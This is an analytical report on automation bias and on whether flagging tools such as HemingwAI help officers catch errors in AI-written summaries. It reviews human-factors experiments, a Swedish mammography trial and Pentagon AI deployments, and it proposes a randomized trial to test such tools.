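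The best existing measure had a correlation of about 0.8 with the human ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking. For individual pairs of answers to prompts from real chatbot users, none of the four measures Wu and colleagues tested exceeded 0.70 for any model. The researchers conclude that current methods do not match human judgments very well. That is harsh for a correlation of 0.8, but a reviewer who opens the samples behind a warning will sometimes find that they all mean the same thing. After a few such cases, the reviewer may stop opening them.

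A check that matched these ratings more closely would not necessarily be better at finding errors, because participants judged how similar sentences were, not whether they were true. Two sentences that differ only in "fourteen" and "forty" are similar in most respects, but that difference is what the officer is checking for.

#### Answers from different models

None of these experiments showed people answers from different models, although one of RELIC's users suggested adding them. Xu and colleagues tested a display of two likely answers, but both came from the same model. In a survey of 1,000 AI users by Warren and colleagues, comparing several chatbots was one of the two least common ways of checking an answer, along with asking the chatbot how confident it was. Looking for more information online was among the most common.

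A conflict between models may also be harder to resolve than the contradiction about Brazil, which a reader could settle by comparing two numbers in the text. If one model gives fourteen trucks and another gives forty, nothing in the two answers shows which is right, so the officer would still have to open the patrol's report.

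## Unflagged errors, time pressure and earlier automated aids

A missing flag suggests that a claim is safe. The studies of highlighted text did not measure how many errors people miss in the unhighlighted parts, but researchers have studied this problem in older aids that monitor aircraft instruments or mark possible tumors on X-rays. People often miss what such an aid misses, but they may still do better with the aid than without it.

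### Responding to alarms and trusting silence

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call acting on an aid's alarm "compliance" and relaxing when the aid is silent "reliance". Because "reliance" often covers both, "trust in silence" is a clearer name for the second.

More false alarms should mainly give reviewers less reason to act on flags, while more missed errors should mainly give them less reason to trust unflagged outputs.

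Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, suggested this distinction after an experiment on a simulated production task. Students judged visual signals with help from a warning indicator whose accuracy varied between groups. They partly adjusted to its accuracy but kept responding to invalid warnings throughout the experiment. Invalid warnings were hardest to ignore when the display combined them with the information the students were judging. A false highlight inside a summary might therefore be harder to dismiss than a false flag in a separate list.

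*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested false alarms and misses separately. Thirty-two students used a joystick to track a target while watching a hard-to-read gauge. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. One group had no aid, and the others had a voice alarm that was either perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses.

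| Aid | Failures announced, out of 40 | False alarms, out of 40 | Seconds to respond to an announced failure | Detection score, *d*′ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | – | 0.91 (no announcement) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0.41 | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 1.69 | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 0.37 | 2.61 |

A higher detection score means people were better at distinguishing failures from normal readings. People with the false-alarm-prone aid took about four times as long to respond to a real alarm as people with the perfect aid, probably because they checked the gauge first. People with the miss-prone aid were not slower to respond when an alarm sounded, but they seem to have kept watching the gauge during silence, leaving less attention for the joystick task. Their average tracking error before any alarm was 182, compared with 98 for people with the perfect aid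 and 131 for people with no aid.

The tracking error was 243 in the group with false alarms, even though that aid never missed a failure, so its silence could be trusted completely. False alarms therefore damaged people's responses to both the aid's alarms and its silence. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and may lose trust in the whole aid. In a 2009 experiment by Rice, people searched aerial photographs for weapons. False alarms and misses each mainly damaged one response but also weakened the other.

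The false-alarm-prone aid had a precision of 56% (40/72), and people were worse at detecting failures with it than with no aid. The text check in the earlier example of 1,000 claims has a precision of only 30%, but it flags 13.5% of claims, whereas the aid sounded an alarm in 90% of trials. An officer who gets eight flags in a summary of sixty claims may tolerate a lower precision than someone who hears an alarm in almost every trial.

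### When a reliable aid misses something

When the miss-prone aid missed a failure, Dixon's students accepted its silence only 5% of the time. They knew what kind of error to expect, and the aid missed four out of five failures. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested a much more reliable aid.

Eighty students flew simulated flights with 100 events that required a response, such as a gauge entering a red zone. Half of them had a program that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the program could make mistakes but said that the gauges and map were always accurate. The program failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, gives the average scores:

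| What the program did | Events | Correct responses with it | Correct responses without it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gave a correct instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 (implied) |
| All | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that people with the program missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for people without it, and followed 65% of the wrong instructions. Researchers use the term automation bias for this tendency to follow an automated aid, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no alert, instead of looking at other evidence.

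Over all 100 events in the 1999 paper, people with the program gave five more correct responses than people without it. They gave 11.2 more on the 88 events the program handled correctly, or 0.127 more per event, and 6.2 fewer on the twelve it got wrong, or 0.516 fewer per event. According to the paper's abstract, people without the program outperformed those with it, but that is true only of those twelve events. If people had behaved the same way with a worse program, they would have given fewer correct responses overall than people without it once the program was wrong about more than 0.127 / (0.127 + 0.516), or 20%, of events.

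Comparing this with Dixon's result suggests that people are least likely to catch a miss when misses are rare. A better check could miss fewer errors but make each one it misses harder to notice. The comparison is rough, since the tasks differed and Dixon's students knew which kind of error their aid made.

On average, the students thought the program announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so overrating the program does not explain why they missed events. In a second experiment, Skitka tested 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Adding a second person, telling people that they must verify every instruction, and displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction had no significant effect. Training that explained both kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it did not reduce the number of unannounced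 events they missed. A reminder to read unflagged claims carefully may therefore not help the officer much.

Professional pilots also trusted false alarms in simulated flights described by Aviation Today. Nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, although they later said that such a message was not enough evidence by itself. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss events that the automation did not announce.

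Skitka's experiment gives one value for the main unknown in the earlier break-even formula, the share of unflagged errors that people still catch. That share fell from 97% without the aid to 59% with it. But the students could see every gauge on the screen, whereas the officer has to open the patrol's report to see that "forty trucks" is wrong. An officer who only skims probably catches few such errors even without the aid, so missing flags can't make the results much worse. The aid could do more harm when an officer would otherwise have opened many reports, because a missing flag is a reason not to open them.

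### How reliable an aid must be

Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined results from earlier experiments to estimate how often an aid must be right before people do better with it than without it. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis more formally for US air traffic control. Using 12 studies, they found a similar threshold of 65% correct, but with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 72%. They found no reliable relationship between an aid's benefit and its sensitivity, false-alarm rate or precision.

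A text check can easily pass this threshold without being useful. In the example of 1,000 claims, the check classifies 895 correctly, or 89.5%. A program that never flagged anything would classify 950 correctly, or 95%.

Rein and colleagues had the same difficulty with a program that predicts when aircraft will come too close together. The program met the threshold when they counted each pair of aircraft it correctly ignored as a success, and fell short when they did not. Percent correct is more informative in an experiment like Dixon's, where half the trials contained a failure. A 65% rule would be almost meaningless for an officer checking a summary with few errors.

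### Two generations of aids in cancer screening

In breast cancer screening, as in the officer's task, a reader has to find rare problems among many normal cases. Early computer-aided detection programs marked suspicious areas on mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). Some studies found that radiologists detected more cancers with these programs, while others found almost no effect.

Other studies found evidence of harm. Alberdi and colleagues found in 2004 that readers using such a program missed more of the cancers it had not marked, the same kind of error Skitka's students made. Fenton and colleagues found in 2007 that radiologists using computer-aided detection had lower specificity, meaning they correctly cleared a smaller share of women without cancer.

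A newer system did better in a Swedish trial that randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, 2026). The trial included 105,934 women, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026).

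| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row comes from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, the second from HealthDay, and the last two from the medical reference service epocrates. AI-supported reading found more cancers without increasing false alarms and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44.2%.

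The higher sensitivity mostly reflects more cancers found at screening, rather than fewer found between screenings. It matches the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total found at or between screenings, 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%. The rate at screening rose by 1.4 per 1,000, but the rate between screenings fell by only 0.21, which could be due to chance. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have come to light before the next screening. AI-supported reading took much less of the radiologists' time. By the stricter measure of cancers found between screenings, it was no worse than reading by two radiologists, but the trial did not show that it was better.

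#### Why the newer system may have done better

One likely reason is the accuracy of the program used in the trial, Transpara version 1.7, which scores each exam from 1 to 10. In a separate test, reported in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, this version gave the highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening and 45.0% of those found between screenings. A newer version had an AUROC of 0.93 for both kinds of cancer together, compared with 0.52 to 0.70 for the repeated-sampling checks that Li and colleagues tested on summaries.

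The program's score also determined how many radiologists read each exam. One radiologist read exams with scores from 1 to 9, and two read exams with a score of 10. If every reading counts equally, the 44.2% reduction in workload means about 12% of exams had a second reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the program also gave the radiologists decision support. A score below 10 removed only the second reading, so a radiologist still read every exam.

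A wrong verdict can still mislead trained specialists. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong AI advice made radiologists less accurate at every level of experience. The Swedish trial tested the AI's accuracy, the allocation of readers and the specialists' skill together, so it cannot show how much each contributed to the result.

A staff office could copy this arrangement if one person had time to compare every claim with its source. A second person would then check the flagged claims. An officer with twenty minutes for sixty claims doesn't have time to compare them all, so often nobody would check a claim with a low score.

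The kind of task may matter too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, separates tasks such as reading images from open-ended diagnosis. In the first group, it finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy. Checking a summary probably falls between the two, since the officer has to find the right passage and then interpret it.

### When rejecting a suggestion takes extra work

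Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested a task closer to the officer's. They showed 2,784 people tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. Participants checked each figure against its table and decided whether it was correct. The researchers had actually chosen the figures, and they scored each person on seven figures, four of which were wrong.

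Some participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, while others only had to mark it as wrong. Those with the extra work rejected fewer figures and accepted more of the wrong ones. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy was slightly higher (68% versus 66%). The difference was not significant after adjustment for other factors.

The extra work therefore made people more willing to accept figures without making them less accurate overall. As in Irons's experiment with explanations, people can miss more errors while their overall accuracy stays similar. A tool could reduce this risk by letting the officer mark a claim as unconfirmed with one click. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct them.

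Even with the source on the screen, people caught some kinds of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of the figures with spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of those that broke the rules about which figures to use, even though the rules were at the bottom of the screen. An officer might similarly find it easier to notice a changed number than to judge whether a driver's remark is good enough evidence of a truck's cargo.

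People with more favorable attitudes toward AI accepted more wrong figures. More skeptical participants were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues had measured these attitudes a week earlier, but for fewer than half of the participants. A bonus for accuracy made no clear difference, and neither did starting with three wrong figures in a row. A few early errors may therefore not be enough to make a reviewer more careful.

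The experiment had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it does not show whether the suggestions caused people to miss errors. It also used no flags, and everyone had to judge every figure. An officer who can skip unflagged claims might miss more errors.

### Time pressure

In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) report that earlier reviews found automation bias to be more likely under time pressure. The reviews also found that people are more likely to trust an aid too much when its output is harder to verify. Beck and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues, which found that people stay closer to an AI's suggestion when they have less time to decide. These findings suggest that an officer who has to find each claim in forty reports before a briefing is at greater risk of relying too much on an aid.

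The timing data from Beck's experiment are less clear. The time people spent had almost no correlation with accuracy (below 0.04) before adjustment for other factors. After adjustment, people who took longer accepted fewer wrong figures but rejected more correct ones. The researchers did not vary how much time people had, so those who took longer may simply have been more careful.

Flags can also add to the time pressure. At the rate in the earlier example, a summary of sixty claims would have about eight flags. If the officer needs two minutes to look up each one, the flags take 16 of the 20 minutes. That leaves under five seconds for each of the other 52 claims, instead of 20, so the officer would read them less carefully even without assuming that unflagged claims are correct.

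This would still be a good use of the time, because the eight flagged claims would contain an average of 2.4 of the summary's three errors. But if the false-alarm rate doubled, there would be about 14 flags, which would take 28 minutes to check. The officer would run out of time before finishing them and would not read any of the other claims.

The US Army funded Dixon's experiment, but the participants were students. Jovchevski and colleagues describe two military cases, which are not experiments and cannot show how often such errors happen. During the 2003 Iraq War, operators of the US Patriot missile system mistakenly fired on a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew. The operators had followed the system's threat classification even though they had seen that some of its displays were wrong.

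The second case is the Israeli military's use of Lavender, a program that produced lists of potential targets in Gaza. Jovchevski and colleagues cite evidence that analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds on a target before approving it. They argue that errors made without enough time to verify a target are wrongful use of the system, not automation bias. Training or a better display might have helped the Patriot operators, who had reason to doubt what they saw, but analysts with only a few seconds per target would need more time or fewer targets.

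## Checks in use in defense and other workplaces

US military staff can now put the same question to three commercial models. The defense contractor ASRC Federal has also built a program, HemingwAI, that checks a model's answers against reference documents. Either approach could help the staff officer, but ASRC Federal's published tests do not show whether reviewers miss fewer errors when they use HemingwAI.

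### Three models on one platform

The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) quoted a senior official who said in September 2026 that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about half a million of them nearly every day. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure from another official, which suggests that the 1.7 million was out of date.

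On August 31, 2026, the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to its enterprise generative AI portal, which already offered Gemini. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that all three models may handle sensitive unclassified information. Lopez writes in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that users can now get "a first, second and third opinion". In effect, they can compare the models' answers by hand.

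Checking each claim this way would take too long. At 30 seconds to paste each question and read the answer, checking sixty claims with two other models takes an hour. The officer could instead give a second model the whole summary and the source reports and ask it to list the errors. That takes a single prompt, but different models often make the same mistakes. In Song's experiment, even reviews by two different models missed 43% of the planted errors.

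A program could ask all the questions automatically if it had access to the models through an application programming interface (API). In the September article *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that GenAI.mil offered no such access. Without it, methods that need over a thousand calls per summary are impractical. The same official complained of being unable to build agents, but the Defense Department (which the administration calls the War Department) had announced in the spring that personnel had deployed hundreds of thousands of them, so the official may not have known everything the platform offered.

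Another official told Vincent that staff must run every product through AI at least once before bringing it in, partly to make them learn the tools. Running a product through AI does not in itself check it. The analyst behind the false report about the Chinese ship used AI a second time, to format the report, and the error remained.

When the platform opened, users were largely responsible for checking its output. Staff quoted in DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) had received little or no training, and an infantry corporal warned that people had to fact-check whatever the models wrote. Gemini reportedly placed citation markers beside material it had looked up, by default from stored web pages, but users still had to open the source and judge whether it supported the claim. Lopez reports that staff can now take free training on each model.

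### Classified networks and official guidance

The officer's overnight reports would probably be classified, and the versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil are for unclassified work. Public sources only partly describe the models on classified networks. The War Department has agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on those networks, but its announcement names no specific models. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) notes that it was unclear how the department would use the tools. In September, Harper's official still described putting the most advanced models on the secret and top-secret networks as a future step.

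Some classified systems already had commercial models by then. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work that had used Anthropic's models had moved to other companies' models. He also said that users of Maven, a military system from Palantir, had tried newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster. CamoGPT, an older military chatbot, can process classified information on the secret-level network, according to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*.

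Some staff may therefore be able to compare models on classified material, but these accounts include no example of a tool that checks a model's output there. Michael called the Pentagon's earlier dependence on one model a mistake because that model might have fallen behind its rivals, and did not mention using a second model to find errors.

Official guidance has focused on choosing suitable uses and educating users. The Pentagon set up Task Force Lima in 2023 to study generative AI. The *Task Force Lima Executive Summary*, from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), lists hallucinations and limited testing methods among the technology's problems. It recommends plain-language guidance for users, test teams in pilot projects and new evaluation techniques. Such techniques can show how often a system fails, but an officer reading an AI-written summary needs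 to know which of its claims are wrong. The Task Force Lima document does not mention automated checks on individual outputs.

The same office released a toolkit for managers of generative AI projects in December 2024. CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) describes 33 additional tools and a guide for deciding whether generative AI suits a task. This announcement does not mention automated output checks either. Nor does the Department of War's announcement of ChatGPT Mil, the version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, which the department recommends for document-heavy work such as planning and logistics.

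### How HemingwAI works

HemingwAI is an entailment check for defense documents. Adams and Banerjee (2026) presented it in *HemingwAI*, a paper at the Naval Postgraduate School's acquisition research symposium. All six of the paper's authors work for ASRC Federal, which developed the program and has a commercial interest in its success.

After a language model answers a user's question with the help of a library of reference documents, HemingwAI breaks the answer into "triplets". The term usually means a subject, a relation and an object, such as "convoy K7, entered, quarry". HemingwAI searches the library for passages about each triplet and labels the claim supported, contradicted or unverifiable. A small language model also rates the whole answer for relevance, subjectivity and completeness.

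The program displays its answer with supported claims in green and contradicted ones in yellow. Clicking a green claim opens the page that supports it. The program is designed to work on networks with no outside connection, and by default it uses Llama 3.2, an open model from 2024 that runs on local computers.

Triplets could work poorly for intelligence reports. The driver's remark that the trucks might be carrying ammunition does not fit easily into three parts, and a program that reduces it to "trucks, carried, ammunition" omits both the doubt and the speaker. HemingwAI's published tests used no such reports, so it is unknown whether HemingwAI does this. The completeness rating also deserves caution because, in the tests on medical notes by Fox and colleagues, models judging whole notes were barely better than chance at noticing omissions.

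HemingwAI reports a "confidence score", which is the share of claims it could verify. In one example it verified 18 of 22 claims, for a score of 81.8%. This is not the probability that the answer is right. The whole answer could be correct if the other four claims are true but the library lacks the right page, and the score would be the same if they were fabrications. As with agreement between samples, a plain count such as "18 of 22 claims verified" would be less misleading than a percentage.

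### The benchmark result

Adams and Banerjee tested HemingwAI on HaluBench, a set of about 15,000 questions and answers, each with a reference passage and a label for whether the answer contains a hallucination. They report that, on random samples of 100, HemingwAI was 11% to 21% more accurate than Llama 3.2 used alone as a detector.

They do not say whether these are percentage points. If Llama was right 60% of the time, a gain of 21% could mean 81% accuracy or about 73%. Accuracy also combines misses and false alarms, so the gain does not show how many flags would be false in a summary with few errors.

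The comparison may also have been uneven. HemingwAI could retrieve the reference passage, but Adams and Banerjee do not mention giving it to Llama, which they asked to judge each question and answer. If Llama did not have the passage, much of the gain may have come from access to the evidence. A fairer baseline would have been Llama with the passage in its prompt, or a small checker trained for this task, such as MiniCheck.

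The samples were also small, and at 70% accuracy a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Adams and Banerjee found a gain in every sample, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole effect, but it could explain much of the spread between 11% and 21%. They used small samples to imitate real use. Running all 15,000 examples would have cut the margin to less than one point.

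### The pilot and the review burden

The pilot used public Army manuals, each several hundred pages long. Experts from ASRC Federal asked the system questions based on their own knowledge and judged its answers. Adams and Banerjee conclude that the experts' judgments agreed strongly with HemingwAI's, and that the tool can therefore reduce analysts' review burden.

The second conclusion does not follow from the first. Adams and Banerjee do not report a comparison group, how many errors HemingwAI missed, or how much time was spent on reviews. They also do not say how many questions the experts asked or how often the experts agreed with the program. The experts worked for the developer and had met with its team regularly since early in the project, so they were not independent judges.

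The examples also leave room for doubt. In one, the experts asked how the Army's main operations manual, FM 3-0, had changed its treatment of intelligence preparation between the 2022 and 2025 editions. HemingwAI verified every claim in the response and gave it a score of 100%, and the experts confirmed the verification. But the nine publications that Adams and Banerjee cite as the pilot's documents include neither edition of FM 3-0. The list may be incomplete, but if it is complete, HemingwAI checked a comparison of the two editions without having either.

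In a live demonstration, the model expanded PIR as "Productive Intelligence Requirement". HemingwAI marked this as a contradiction and linked to the paragraph with the correct term, Priority Intelligence Requirements. An experienced intelligence officer would probably have noticed the mistake without the flag.

#### Two ways to save time

A tool like this can shorten a review by making each check faster or by leading the reviewer to skip some checks. Suppose that, for the answer with 22 claims, finding the evidence for a claim takes two minutes without a link and half a minute with one. The four unverified claims have no supporting page, so each still takes two minutes.

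| How the analyst reviews the answer | Minutes |
|---|---:|
| Looks up all 22 claims without links | 44 |
| Checks all 22, using links for the 18 verified claims | 17 |
| Checks only the four unverified claims | 8 |

The links save 27 minutes, even if the analyst ignores the program's verdicts and reads every passage. Skipping the green claims saves another nine minutes but lets through any errors among them. The pilot gives no estimate of how many such errors there are or how often analysts would skip the green claims.

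The links also have the best support from the pilot of any feature. An early version named the right manual but left users to search it for the relevant words, and the experts asked for links to the exact page. This fits Jain and colleagues' finding that evidence helped people more without a verdict than with one. A cautious version of HemingwAI could keep the links and remove the green.

Army manuals are an easy case in one respect, because a manual defines doctrine and a claim about doctrine that matches the current manual is therefore correct. An overnight report can contain errors or go out of date within hours, whereas manuals change every few years. A good result on manuals would not show that the program works on the officer's forty reports.

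### What records from the workplace cannot show

An office that used HemingwAI for a few months could count the program's flags and how many of them reviewers confirmed. These two numbers give the precision of the flags, but not how many errors the program missed.

In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, reviewers would confirm 40 of 135 flags. The program's sensitivity would be 80% if it missed 10 errors and 20% if it missed 160, but the office's records would look the same in both cases.

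To tell these cases apart, someone has to check a random sample of the unflagged claims, and a small sample can mislead. If 865 unflagged claims contained 10 errors, a sample of 100 would include none of them about 29% of the time. An office that found no errors in its sample could rule out 160 missed errors but not 24, which would put the sensitivity at 40/64, or 62.5%.

Medical researchers have done more than the HemingwAI pilot to find missed errors. Masimov and colleagues also checked a sample of the claims their program had accepted, and the Swedish breast-screening trial counted cancers discovered after screening. A false claim in a briefing may never be discovered, so waiting for complaints would miss many errors.

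A complete count of flagged and missed errors would not show what the reviewers would have found without the program. Comparing error rates before and after its introduction would not settle this, because the office may have changed its language model at the same time. Much of the Pentagon changed models in 2026. Comparing staff who choose to use the program with those who don't would not settle it either, because more careful staff may adopt it first.

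### A trial that could answer the question

A trial can avoid these problems by randomly assigning officers to review summaries with or without flags, when the researchers already know which claims are wrong. The preparation could go as follows:

1. A current model writes 40 summaries of reports from past exercises, with about 60 claims each.
2. Two analysts with plenty of time compare every claim with the reports and settle their disagreements. They also list important facts that each summary omits.
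3. The program checks the summaries once, and the researchers save its flags so that every officer who reviews a summary with flags sees the same ones.

Keeping the model's own errors would be better than planting new ones, which may be easier or harder to spot. The error rate should also stay realistic. If officers found a mistake in every other claim, they would soon stop trusting unflagged text, and the trial would understate how much they over-rely on it in normal use.

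Each officer would review four summaries, with twenty minutes for each, and produce the version they would send to the commander. The researchers would mainly measure the number of errors left in that version. They would also count the correct claims that officers had deleted or weakened, since an officer can remove every error by deleting the whole summary.

The researchers should count flagged and unflagged errors separately. Because they know which errors the program missed, they can compare how often officers with and without flags catch those errors, which is impossible with workplace records. If officers without flags catch 50% of them and officers with flags catch 30%, the flags have made people less careful with unmarked text.

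#### How many officers

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two catch rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

independent chances to catch an error. For a drop from 50% to 30%, that is 7.84 × 0.46 / 0.04, or about 90.

If 5% of the claims are wrong, four summaries contain 12 errors, and a program with a sensitivity of 70% leaves 3.6 of them unflagged. An officer's results on these errors are not fully independent, because a careful officer will catch more of them than a careless one. A correlation of 0.1 between one officer's results raises the number of unflagged errors needed per group by a factor of 1 + 2.6 × 0.1 = 1.26, to about 114. At 3.6 unflagged errors per officer, each group needs 32 officers.

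A smaller trial could give a misleadingly good result. If flags also raised the catch rate for flagged errors from 50% to 90%, the overall rate would rise from 50% to 72%, and about 13 officers per group would be enough to detect the increase. But a trial of that size would probably be too small to detect the drop on unflagged errors.

A third group should see links to the source passages without flags or colors. HemingwAI provides both links and verdicts, so a trial with only two groups could not show whether the links or the verdicts helped. Three groups of 32 officers would spend 128 hours reviewing. Labeling the 2,400 claims would take about 160 hours if each analyst needed two minutes per claim.

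Officers should see different sets of summaries, since results from only four summaries could depend on a few unusual errors. They should also stay in the same group throughout, because an officer used to flags might read a summary without them less carefully, which would make the flags look more helpful than they were.

People may behave differently after weeks of use, once they have learned how often the flags are wrong. The researchers could repeat the trial after the same officers have used the program in exercises for two months. Real briefings would be unsuitable for the trial because the researchers would have to let known errors reach a commander.
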